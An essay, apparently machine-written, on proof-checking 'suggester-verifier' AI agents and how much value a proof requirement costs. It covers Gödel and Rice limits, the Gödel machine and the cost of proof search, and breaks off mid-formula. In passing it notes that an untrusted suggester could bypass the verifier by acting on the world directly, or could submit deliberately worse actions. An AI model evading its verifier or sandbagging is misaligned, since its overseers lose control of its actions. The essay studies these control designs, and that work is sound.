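# Does Demanding Proofs Forfeit the Power of an Agent's Search Component?

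## What is a suggester-verifier agent, and what could it lose?

A suggester-verifier agent is an artificial decision-maker that divides the choice of an action between two programs. The suggester is a powerful search program that nobody fully trusts. It proposes an action together with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as some default. The verifier is a short, simple program that checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action; if not, it takes the default. Fallenstein and Soares, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, described the design in 2014 in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They wanted a simple model of an AI that rewrites its own code and needs firm grounds for concluding that a rewrite is safe.

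With this arrangement, the agent's safety does not depend on how the suggester works, but some of the suggester's strength may be wasted. If the suggester finds an excellent action but no proof for it, the agent does whatever it would have done without any search. How much is wasted depends first on what the agent has to prove.

### Proofs, proof checkers and expected utility

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof, and rules of inference for deriving further sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a computer must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last sentence is the theorem. The usual choice of theory is ZFC,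 the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. Below, T stands for whichever theory the agent's proofs must use.

Checking a proof therefore means going down the list line by line. This takes no insight, though finding a proof may take a great deal. A checker can also be very small. Metamath, a public project for writing proofs in computer-readable form, has a main collection of over 40,000 proofs built up from the axioms of ZFC. Every step is written out, so the checking programs don't have to make any inferences, and one of them, by the programmer Raph Levien, is about 300 lines of Python. Five checkers, written independently in five programming languages, routinely check the whole collection, so a single programming error is unlikely to let a bad proof through. Fallenstein and Soares assume a simple and trustworthy verifier, and such verifiers already exist.

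A checker cannot test whether the axioms are true or whether a formula expresses what its writer meant. If the axioms contradict each other, every sentence has a proof that a flawless checker will accept.

The proofs are about expected utility. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it. For example, suppose a program controls a reservoir gate on an evening with a 50% chance of a storm. If the gate stays shut, the utility is 0.8 in dry weather, because the water is saved, and 0 in a storm, because the town floods. The expected utility is half of 0.8 plus half of 0, or 0.40. If the gate stands half open, the utility might be 0.6 in dry weather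 and 0.8 in a storm, for an expected utility of 0.70.

The probabilities and utilities in such a sum come from the agent's world model, its formal description of the environment. EU(o, a) is the expected utility, under this model, of taking action a after observing o.

### The design step by step

In Fallenstein and Soares's version the agent makes one observation o, from a finite set of possible observations, and then chooses one action from a finite set of actions. A fallback policy fixes the default: it is an ordinary program that takes in o and returns an action, fallback(o). The suggester also takes in o. It returns either an error value or a pair consisting of an action a and a proof, in T, of the sentence

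EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

This sentence is the target theorem. The verifier checks whether the proof is a valid proof of the target theorem for this observation and action. If it is, the agent takes action a. If the suggester returned the error value or a faulty proof, the agent takes fallback(o).

In the reservoir example, o is the evening's weather report and river level, and fallback(o) is to leave the gate shut. The suggester might return "open the gate halfway" with a proof that 0.70 is at least 0.40.

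Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, wrote the procedure as three lines of pseudocode that run the suggester, verify what it returns, and use the default if verification fails. They were building a working agent for Botworld, a simulated grid inhabited by robots that can inspect, build and reprogram one another. They estimated that this would take about four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the verified programming tools it relied on. That estimate is for an agent that can also replace itself with a provably safe successor, so it doesn't show how much work the basic design would take.

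The suggester and the fallback policy have to be programs that run, but EU does not. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, and never has to compute its value for any action. This makes the agent much more practical, since an exact expected utility over a long future may be far beyond any computer. A proof can compare two quantities without calculating either. In the reservoir case, it would be enough to show that a half-open gate yields at least 0.6 in any weather while a shut one averages 0.4, without calculating the exact figure of 0.70.

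An action in this model also includes the state the agent leaves itself in, so rewriting its own code is subject to the same target theorem as moving a robot arm. Proofs about rewrites face a particular difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. A consistent theory cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent cannot fully trust a successor that reasons in the same theory.

Fallenstein and Soares define the suggester as an algorithm that returns an answer, but they don't specify how long it may take. An agent in the world has to act by some deadline, whether or not the proof is finished. Its proof budget is the time and computation available before that deadline.

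### A floor under the agent's choices

The argument for the design is that if T proves only truths, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, as measured by EU. The agent takes either the fallback action, in which case the two do equally well, or a proposed action a. It takes a only if T contains a proof that EU(o, a) is at least EU(o, fallback(o)), so the inequality holds.

This argument holds whether the suggester is brilliant, broken or hostile. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a paper of November 2026, describes AI systems in which a "statistical proposer" writes candidate programs and mathematical proofs and a "deductive verifier" tests them. It likewise observes that the check holds even if the proposer is merely a lucky guesser. The argument does require that T proves no false target theorem, that the verifier has no bugs, and that the suggester can affect the world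 only through what it hands to the verifier. A suggester that could write to the gate's motor directly, for example, could bypass the verifier.

The result guarantees a minimum but doesn't determine how far above it the agent gets. A suggester that always returned the error value would satisfy it. So would one that found an action worth 0.95 but submitted one worth 0.41 with a valid proof. Fallenstein and Soares make this point with a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who hoped for an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The proof requirement covers only the part about destruction. Whether the agent is beneficial depends on the suggester, so the designers have to pick one they have reason to hope will submit good actions.

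The floor's value depends on the fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a starting point because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. That is sensible for an agent whose actions are the main danger. But for the reservoir on a stormy night, doing nothing floods the town half the time, so a guarantee of doing at least that well is weak.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, calls agents of this kind "meliorizing" because they depart from the default only to improve on it. The name is slightly too strong, since the target theorem uses ≥ and the agent may therefore also replace the default with something exactly as good.

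The verifier's guarantee is that it never passes an action worse than the fallback, but it may reject any number of better ones. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that accept or reject updates to programs, which they call gates. They proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in full generality, no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound (accepting only genuine improvements) and complete (accepting all of them). Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

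A suggester-verifier agent keeps soundness and gives up completeness. The theorem does not establish how much the agent loses as a result, since it relies on programs built to contradict the verifier, which are hardly typical proposals. Moser and colleagues also show that the agent has both properties if the verifier judges a finite list of proposals only by a score that it can compute in limited time.

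### The Gödel machine

Much of the argument about what an agent loses by demanding proofs began with the Gödel machine, an older relative of the suggester-verifier agent. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, as soon as it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with some ordinary problem-solving method and runs a proof searcher alongside it that tries out pairs of a rewrite and a proof. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment, and its utility function. Its target theorem compares making the rewrite now with leaving the program as it is, which includes continuing to search for better rewrites. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is therefore a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to go on running itself.

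This sets a much higher minimum standard than "do nothing" would. An accepted rewrite has to compare well with everything the machine might have found by waiting, which is why Schmidhuber can describe each accepted rewrite as globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. It also makes the target theorem much harder to prove, because the proof has to cover the machine's future behaviour. His standard version requires the rewrite to be strictly better, with > in place of ≥, and he gives the weaker form as an alternative. For any suggester-verifier agent, a better fallback policy gives a better guarantee but leaves fewer proposals that can pass.

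### Measuring the loss

For a given observation o, we can define three nested sets of available actions. The good actions are those whose EU is at least that of the fallback action, whether or not anyone can prove it. The provably good actions are the subset of these for which T contains a proof of the target theorem. The smallest set contains the provably good actions whose proof the suggester finds within the proof budget. The fallback action belongs to all three sets, since every number is at least as large as itself, so none of them is empty.

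Soares remarked in his 2014 report that only some safe policies are provably safe. Schmidhuber had already identified this limit, and a second one, for the Gödel machine. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, because any consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths without a proof. With limited power, it must also ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove in the time and memory it has.

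The loss at o is the highest EU among the good actions minus the highest EU among the actions with a proof in time. Suppose the suggester at the reservoir can propose two other plans besides a half-open gate. The first is a schedule of gate settings through the night, worth 0.90. Its target theorem has a proof, but the proof is too long for the suggester to find before the rain starts. The second plan hands the gate over to a new control program. It is worth 0.95, but its value depends on a fact about that program that T cannot prove.

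| Action | EU |
|---|---|
| Fallback action (gate shut) | 0.40 |
| Best action proved within the budget (gate half open) | 0.70 |
| Best provably good action (schedule of settings) | 0.90 |
| Best good action (new control program) | 0.95 |

The agent loses 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. It loses 0.05 of this because no proof exists and 0.20 because the suggester did not find a proof that does exist. The best good action would have gained 0.55 over the fallback, and the agent gains 0.30, or about 55% of that.

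Faster computers, a better search method or an earlier start could recover some or all of the 0.20, but none of the 0.05. To recover the 0.05, someone would have to strengthen T with more axioms. That is always possible in a trivial sense, since one can add the missing sentence itself as an axiom. But each new axiom must also be true for the guarantee to hold.

These figures assume that the suggester submits the best action it has proved. The target theorem does not require that, so if the suggester submits a worse action, the additional loss is due to the suggester rather than the rule. The figures also assume that an agent without the rule would find the action worth 0.95. A real search program might have stopped at 0.85, in which case the loss from the proof requirement would be only 0.15. Without a verifier, a suggester that nobody fully trusts might even have chosen something worth 0.10.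 The proof requirement protects against such choices, and the loss figure does not include that benefit.

The calculation also leaves out the gap between EU and real value. All four values are values of EU, which is only as good as the world model. If the model puts the chance of a storm at one half and the true chance is nine in ten, a valid proof about EU remains valid, but the agent may still choose badly. Such an error can make an action's real value lower or higher than its EU, and it would affect an agent that acted on EU without proofs just as much. But it does weaken the assurance that proofs provide. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but defend it as a natural one for reasoning about source code.

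Moser and colleagues give an extreme example of how a guarantee about a stand-in can mislead. They construct a chain of program updates in which every step raises the score that the gate can compute but lowers the true score, even though the gate applies its test correctly. Their gate runs programs for a limited time instead of checking proofs, but a proof about a flawed EU can mislead in the same way.

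### Two expectations

People who have thought about proof requirements disagree sharply about how large the loss will be in practice.

The optimistic view is that the suggester, because it chooses what to propose, can look from the start for actions that are both valuable and easy to prove good, rather than take the best action it can think of and then look for a proof. A powerful suggester should be good at that too. In the reservoir example, it might find a simpler schedule worth 0.89 whose proof takes a minute. Schmidhuber wrote that even the limits of provability "should not worry us", since where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This argument is weak, because humans adopt unproved improvements all the time, based on trials and experience.

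Recent optimism rests more on progress in tools. The talk *Provably Safe AI*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that a powerful AI write both a tool and a proof that the tool meets a human specification. The speaker says that verifying a proof is much easier than finding one, however long the proof is. This supports trust in the verifier but does not address the suggester's half of the work.

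Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, comes closer to a demonstration. Amin argues that language models can now supply changes to a running system together with the proofs that a small trusted checker requires, and has built a programming-language interpreter that accepts changes to its own rules only with such proofs. The proofs must show that a change extends the language without altering its existing behaviour. The interpreter accepted a new rule under which applying a number to other numbers multiplies them all, so that "2 3 4" in brackets evaluates to 24, while ordinary addition works as before. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no proof could exist that this preserved the old behaviour. That rejection was not a loss, since a rejected proposal counts as a loss only if it was good, and this one did break the condition.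 The example is only a partial demonstration, however, because it is much easier to state and prove that a change disturbs nothing than that it is at least as good, all things considered.

On the pessimistic view, proofs of the target theorem will be so rare outside toy problems that the agent will mostly run its fallback policy and the suggester will add almost nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, where they write that proving that most changes to an AI system are beneficial on balance is "impossible in practice". Their example is a coding agent that receives an extra tool for running tests. The tool may help or simply confuse the agent, depending on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and no one knows how to turn that dependence into a theorem.

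So they dropped the proofs and kept the self-modification. Their system edits its own code, tries each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of the versions that still work. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. None of the changes came with a proof, so an agent with the same suggester and a strict verifier would presumably have stayed at 20.0%. The experiment shows that a large gain can consist entirely of changes made without proofs. It does not show that proofs could not have been found, since nobody looked for any.

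Fallenstein and Soares lean towards the pessimists on this point. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a later paper of theirs, says real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It presents the proof-based setting as the best available formal model of how an agent can reason about agents more capable than itself.

The disagreement is largely about how close the best provable proposals come to the best proposals of any kind, and how quickly a strong suggester can find the provable ones. An obvious measure is the acceptance rate, the share of decisions in which a proposal has a valid proof and replaces the fallback action, but it has to be read together with the size of the gains. An agent could accept a proposal at almost every step and improve on its fallback by a hundredth each time, or accept one a month and capture most of the possible gain.

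## How many good actions cannot be proved good?

Some truths have no proof, so a suggester-verifier agent must sometimes reject a good action, however strong its suggester is. Such an action is easy to construct, but the construction needs an unusual kind of payoff. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about EU, this loss does not occur.

### What Gödel and Rice proved

Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems in 1931. They apply to any theory T that is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can recognise. The first theorem is that there is a sentence T neither proves nor refutes. The second is that T cannot prove the sentence that expresses T's consistency.

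A version of the first theorem in bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* follows from a short argument. Assume that T proves only truths, and let M be a program that lists the theorems of T one by one and stops if it finds the sentence "M never stops". If M stopped, that sentence would be a theorem and therefore true, which is a contradiction. So M never stops, and the sentence is true. But T cannot prove it, because M would then find it among the theorems and stop.

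Rice's theorem (1953) concerns any property of a program's behaviour (what it outputs for each input) that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reproduces the standard proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Suppose the property is "opens the gate halfway on a stormy night". To find out whether some program X ever finishes running, we can write a new program that first runs X and then opens the gate halfway. The new program has the property exactly when X finishes. A perfect checker of gate programs could therefore also be used to find out which programs finish, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

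Rice's theorem implies that if T proves only truths, there are programs for which T neither proves nor refutes the property. Otherwise, an algorithm could decide the property for every program by searching through T's proofs in order. For a property like "never opens the gate fully", all of these unsettled programs are in fact safe, because a program that does open the gate fully does so after finitely many steps on some input, and a list of those steps is a proof that it is unsafe.

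Some safe programs therefore have no proof of safety. But neither theorem shows how often a suggester would propose one, or how much the agent would lose by going without it. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs.

### A bet that T cannot approve

Suppose a machine lists every proof in T and stops if it reaches a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The agent can take a ticket that pays 1 if the machine runs forever and 0 if it stops. The fallback action is worth 0.5.

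Such machines exist, at least on paper. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose program is a table of states, so the number of states measures how complicated the program is. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, May 2016) describes one with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove runs forever, if certain strong assumptions about sets are consistent. Others have since found much smaller ones. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest as of 21 October 2026 had 215 states. It goes through the proofs of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. ZF and ZFC prove exactly the same statements about which machines run forever.

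If T is consistent, the ticket is worth 1 and the agent should take it. T can easily prove that the ticket is worth either 0 or 1, so the target theorem, that it is worth at least 0.5, is equivalent to the claim that the machine never stops, and therefore to T's consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this. The agent takes the fallback action and loses 0.5, and a faster computer or a cleverer suggester would not change that.

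The refusal is odd, because the agent's designers have already staked more than 0.5 on the same fact. Their guarantee that the agent never does worse than its fallback policy is worthless if T is inconsistent, so anyone willing to switch the agent on should also be willing to buy it the ticket. The designers could add T's consistency as a new axiom, which has its own risks, but the same problem would arise for the enlarged theory with a new machine and ticket. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that serves the same purpose for a theory much stronger than ZFC.

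The ticket pays only if a machine runs forever, so no one could ever collect the winnings. The difficulty depends on this feature.

### How narrow the gap is

Suppose instead that a program computes EU(o, a) exactly and then finishes. A record of its run is a finite list of simple steps, and any T with basic arithmetic can verify each of them, so the record is a proof of the value of EU(o, a). The same holds for the fallback action, and comparing the two fractions takes one more line. Every true target theorem therefore has a proof, so the good actions are exactly the provably good ones. Nobody has to prove beforehand that the program will finish, because the completed run shows that it does. Schmidhuber built a version of this idea into the Gödel machine. One of its instructions turns the current contents of part of its memory into a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest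 way to learn its output.

This affects the reservoir example, in which a new control program was worth 0.95 but had no proof. If the list of possible storms were finite and the program had to run for just one night, anyone could prove its value by running it against each storm and averaging the results. The example works only if the program's value depends on something that cannot be checked this way, such as an unlimited future.

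Often no program can output EU exactly, because it involves an infinite sum or a number with endless digits, but an approximation is nearly as good. Suppose that for any margin of error ε, a program can return an estimate of EU and a proof in T that the estimate is off by at most ε. Let x be the estimate for the proposed action and y the estimate for the fallback action. If x − ε is at least y + ε, T can prove the target theorem. If the proposed action is better by some amount g, this condition is sure to hold once ε is at most g/4. For an action that beats the fallback by 0.01, estimates accurate to 0.0025 are enough. So T can prove the target theorem for every action that is strictly better than the fallback, however small its advantage.

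When an action's value can be computed to any accuracy, a good action can be unprovable only if its value exactly equals the fallback's. Consider a ticket that pays 0.5, less a penalty of 1/2ⁿ if the proof-listing machine stops at step n. Running the machine for long enough gives the ticket's value to any accuracy. If T is consistent, that value is exactly 0.5. The target theorem is again equivalent to T's consistency, so T cannot prove it. This time the agent loses nothing by refusing the ticket, because the fallback is also worth 0.5.

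An unlimited future doesn't necessarily bring the problem back either. Many models of decision-making discount the future, giving later times less weight. Suppose the first step has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that the weights add up to 1. The ticket now pays 1/2 if the machine is still running after one step, another 1/4 if it is still running after two, and so on. If T is consistent, the ticket is worth 1, as before. After one step it has secured 0.5, which is enough for a target theorem with ≥. After two steps it has secured 0.75, which later steps cannot reduce, so a check of two steps proves that the ticket beats the fallback. Against a fallback worth 0.99, the check would take seven steps.

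The same reasoning works for discounted sums in general. Write γₜ for the weight of step t and EU(o, a, t) for the expected utility at that step, which lies between 0 and 1. To prove that action a is at least as good as the fallback action f, it is enough to find one step n for which

Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) up to n ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, f, t) up to n + Σ γₜ after n.

The last term covers the worst case after time n, in which the fallback gets maximum utility and the action gets none. Since the weights have a finite sum, this term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so any strict advantage eventually outweighs it. Fallenstein and Soares rewrite the discounted target theorem in a related way, as an inequality between finite sums that must hold for every choice of two cut-off times. If the weights, their total and the utilities at each step are computable fractions, each case can be checked by a finite calculation.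 If the target theorem is false, the inequality fails in at least one case. In a tie, the inequality holds in every case, but T may not prove that it does.

So incompleteness harms the agent only if no finite calculation can usefully bound the value of its options. This can happen if the agent cares about an endless future without discounting it, or if its world model contains probabilities that nobody can estimate with a known margin of error. Schmidhuber's axioms allow the second case because they permit environments that are only "limit-computable". For these, a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right answer, but there may be no way to tell when it has settled. For example, one can estimate the value of the original ticket at 1 and switch to 0 if the machine stops, but this never justifies calling an estimate of 1 final. Fallenstein and Soares accept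 any definition of EU in the language of set theory, so their framework covers both cases.

A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a computable, discounted EU, under which a strictly better action always has a proof. But if the designer cares about all future times equally, the agent will then pursue a slightly different goal. The proof can also be too long, since a proof that consists of a calculation may be as long as the calculation. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has finitely many positions, about 10⁴⁴ by the paper's figure. Working backwards from the final positions would settle the right move in each, but no computer could get through them all.

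### The wording of the target theorem

All of this treats EU as a function with a value for every action, including those the agent doesn't take. Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that a target theorem about the agent's own program can go badly wrong.

Suppose the fallback action is to take 10 dollars and the alternative is to take 5. The agent takes the alternative if, for some m greater than n, it proves both "if the agent takes the 5, its utility is m" and "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is n". In formal logic, an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. So if the agent takes the 5, the sentence "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" is true, and it would be true with any other number. A proof of that sentence would lead the agent to take the 5, which would make the sentence true.

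Even a T that proves only truths can contain such a proof, and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev constructed an agent for which it does. The construction relies on Löb's theorem, by which T proves S whenever it proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Let S be the sentence that the agent gets only 1 if it takes the 10. From the agent's code, T can prove that if there is a proof of S, the agent will find it and take the 5, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves S. (A full version has to account for how long the agent searches, but the argument works if the limit is high enough.) The agent finds a valid proof, takes the 5 dollars, and does worse than its fallback policy even though T is sound.

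Fallenstein notes that an agent avoids this problem if it only has to prove that its utility will reach some fixed level, say 7. The proof is then about an action the agent actually takes, so the first half of the sentence is true. But the fixed level can be lower than the utility the fallback would have earned, and then the agent isn't guaranteed to match the fallback.

Soares keeps the comparison but rewords it. His target theorem uses do(A := a), an expression from the study of cause and effect. It means setting the agent's action to a in the causal model and working out what follows, regardless of whether the agent's code would ever have chosen a. Each option then has a definite expected utility whichever one the agent takes. The function EU(o, a) serves the same purpose in Fallenstein and Soares's version. With this wording, a sound T cannot prove that the 5 is better than the 10, provided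 that the causal model gives the right values for both.

### Choosing proposals that have proofs

Rice's theorem would be a problem for an agent that had to judge any program it was given, but a suggester chooses its own proposals. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI, argued this point in an online exchange with Fallenstein about MIRI's research.

Steinhardt imagined an AI that wants to replace the part of its code that chooses actions. It should do so only if, from some time onwards, its utility will always be higher than it would have been with the old code. He granted that whether an arbitrary replacement meets this condition is probably undecidable, but the AI can pick a replacement that makes the question easy. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and list every move between regions that might be possible. The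 list may include moves that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. This reduces the problem to a question about a finite diagram, which a computer can always answer. Steinhardt replied to the objection that such simple methods would hamper an AI by saying that they have been very successful at analysing complex software. He accepted that a rule demanding proofs would exclude some changes that are safe but not provably safe, and did not find this very restrictive.

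Fallenstein agreed that undecidability in general was not the problem, and filled in the proof that Steinhardt's condition is undecidable. The proof uses the same device as Moser and colleagues' theorem about gates, a program that runs the checker on itself and then behaves contrary to the result. Fallenstein commented that such proofs always work this way and do not stop a checker from handling an interesting class of programs. MIRI's work had started with demanding a proof for each change. Fallenstein worried instead about trust in successors, since an early AI may have to approve later ones whose designs it cannot foresee.

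The two therefore had little to disagree about on safe but unprovable changes, and the results on approximation support them. However, Steinhardt's method can reject a safe program because its diagram is too coarse. Suppose the regions for the reservoir are low, medium and high water, and a control program keeps the level just below the top by constant small adjustments. A diagram with only three regions has to allow for a move from high water to a flood, so it cannot show that the program is safe. A diagram with finer regions could, but it would be larger and the proof would be longer.

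Gumbau Mezquita draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorems, that generality and certifiable safety "cannot be jointly maximised". The argument has two main parts. First, no algorithm can correctly and efficiently sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Considering only finite machines, as Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes each individual case decidable, but no algorithm can decide in general which safety conditions hold for every finite machine. Second, Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying program whether its next change will keep it safe.

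Both results are about verifiers that must give a verdict on every program. A suggester-verifier agent has no such verifier, since it rejects anything that arrives without a proof. The paper discusses designs like this as proof-carrying code and acknowledges that the verifier stays fast. It correctly notes that the agent can't carry out safe actions whose proofs are too complex, but it doesn't indicate how much this limits the agent.

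The theorems do not support the paper's further conclusion that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. For example, a gate controller could rewrite its schedule every night, forever, using a routine that never touches the program's last line, which always limits the gate to half open. Its behaviour would keep changing, yet one short proof would cover all future versions. The undecidability result shows only that some other self-modifying programs have no such proof. A further theorem in the paper, that a changing system can fool any "bounded" verifier, concerns verifiers that test a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. It does not apply to a proof checker, because a proof about the program's code can cover all inputs at once. The paper does establish that an agent that requires proofs must give up some safe options. Whether to call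 such an agent "not general" is a matter of definition.

### Acting without a proof

Schmidhuber claims that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. Cryptography is a good test of this claim, because people everywhere rely on encryption that has not been proved secure.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody finds an efficient way to recover two large prime numbers from their product. Nobody has found one so far, according to DeepTech's *AI的下一个数学突破会是密码学的噩梦吗* (2026), but there is no proof that none exists. The more basic question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was also still open in late November 2026. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes three known barriers that rule out whole families of possible proofs. However, Basu and Sabin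 report in *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have published proofs on a related problem, and DeepTech quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as feeling strongly, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Such a proof would still not show that RSA is secure, since factoring could be easy even if P and NP differ.

Suppose the operators of the reservoir send commands to the gate over a public network, and the suggester proposes to encrypt them. Almost any engineer would approve, even without a proof that the encryption is unbreakable. But if the agent's target theorem depended on the encryption being unbreakable, the agent would have to reject the proposal unless its designers had written that assumption into its axioms.

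Unproved assumptions can also be wrong. *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, December 2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency was urging an immediate move to stronger encryption after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government agencies added that they saw no immediate, widespread threat. An agent that had refused to rely on those systems would have forgone decades of useful communication, but it would not be exposed to these weaknesses.

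Cryptography doesn't quite settle the matter, however, because Schmidhuber was talking about cases where no proof exists. As far as anyone knows, proofs of these hardness claims may exist but be very hard to find. For a fixed key length, a fixed size of attacking program and a fixed limit on its running time, a finite calculation that tried every attack on every key would show whether any attack succeeds, though no computer could ever complete it for keys of realistic length.

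The consistency of ZFC is a cleaner counterexample. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians rely on its consistency anyway, partly because the axioms seem plausible and partly because decades of work have turned up no contradiction. Most of them would presumably take the ticket that the agent has to refuse. Schmidhuber could answer that a Gödel machine may also change its axioms, but his example is a machine that adds theorems it can already derive, which would speed up its search without making anything new provable.

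A forum post, *A flaw in the Gödel Machine may provide a formal justification for evolution*, objects that ignoring an undecidable improvement is an arbitrary choice. It suggests that the machine should copy itself and make the change in only one of the two copies. The choice is less arbitrary than it looks, because refusing the change preserves the guarantee. If the change is harmful, the altered copy can do harm even though the original is unchanged. Making the copy would also need a proof, like any other action.

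### Are the best actions the unprovable ones?

If the actions without proofs were usually the best ones, excluding even a few of them could lose a lot of value. No general result seems to link an action's value to whether it has a proof. If EU is computable or approximable, unproved actions are not usually the best, since they can at most tie with the fallback. Without that assumption, one can construct examples of either kind. The prize on the original ticket could be a thousand times anything else on offer, measured on a suitable scale. It could also be 0.6 when a provably good action is worth 0.9, in which case the missing proof would lose no value. Schmidhuber notes that in some artificial environments, with some utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem.

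Research on small Turing machines gives some idea of how complicated a program must be before T cannot settle how it behaves. BusyBeaverWiki records that ZF can settle, for every machine with up to five states, whether it ever stops when started on an empty tape. There is a 215-state machine for which ZF cannot settle this, and nobody knows where between six and 215 states the boundary lies. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at 20 or below. If so, a program whose behavior T cannot settle could fit on a single page. But the 215-state machine was built to search endlessly for contradictions in set theory, and a reservoir controller has no reason to resemble it. Schmidhuber similarly argues that Rice's theorem depends on infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

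A better reason to suspect that strong actions are hard to prove good is that many of the most capable programs today are large neural networks, and people cannot explain in detail why they work. A suggester's best control program might well be one of these. But if the network is fixed, the world model is computable and the running time is limited, the program's value is still the result of a finite calculation. A proof of that value therefore exists, though it may be far too long for anyone to write down.

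## What does it cost to find the proofs?

If EU is computable, any action strictly better than the fallback can be proved better, but the suggester still has to find the proof before its proof budget runs out. How much computation this takes depends on how the suggester searches and how long the shortest proof is. Blind search takes far too much computation to be practical. An intelligent suggester avoids most of that work, but it still has to produce a proof at least as long as the shortest one.

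### Checking is quick, blind search is not

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) estimates both computing times. To check a line of a proof, a program tests whether it is an axiom and, if not, searches for the earlier lines it follows from. The number of lines and the time for each search both grow at most in proportion to the proof's length L, so checking takes on the order of L² steps. A proof of a million symbols would take about a trillion steps, or some minutes on an ordinary computer.

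The simplest way to find a proof is to check every bit string in order of length. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of up to L bits, so this takes up to about 2^(L+1) · L² steps, and every extra bit roughly doubles the work. Finding a 1,000-bit proof, which is about as long as one English sentence, could take 10³⁰⁷ steps this way.

Leonid Levin proposed a better method in 1973. Levin search runs programs that might print the answer, giving each program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the computing time. If some l-bit program finds and checks an answer in t steps, the search finds one in about 2^l · t steps. This helps because a short program can print a very long proof. For example, a one-page routine that works through a million storms one by one would print a proof long enough to fill a library.

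The Gödel machine starts with a proof searcher of this kind. Schmidhuber calls the programs proof techniques and assigns each technique w a probability P(w) in advance. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2^(−i) for 2^i · P(w) steps. Each phase has twice the time of the last. If w would find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, so the search counts as optimal in the usual notation of computer science, which ignores constant factors. But for a technique of 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of code, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the technique needed a thousandth of a second to find the proof, the search would take about three billion times the age of the universe.

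Schmidhuber offers two ways to speed up the proof search. The machine can replace its own proof searcher with a faster one, and after a success it can spend half its search time on techniques that build on the one that worked. Both apply only after the machine has proved a first target theorem, so neither shortens that first search. The designers can shorten it by adding useful theorems to the axioms, but Schmidhuber leaves open which ones.

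Hutter's own algorithm, usually called HSEARCH, computes a given function almost as fast as the fastest program that provably computes it. It divides its time among three processes:

- One process gets 10% of the time and lists all proofs, looking for any that show that some program computes the function within some time bound.
- Another gets 10% and works out what these time bounds come to for the input at hand.
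- The last gets 80% and runs the program with the best bound so far.

For any provably correct program p with a provable time bound t_p, the running time on input x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

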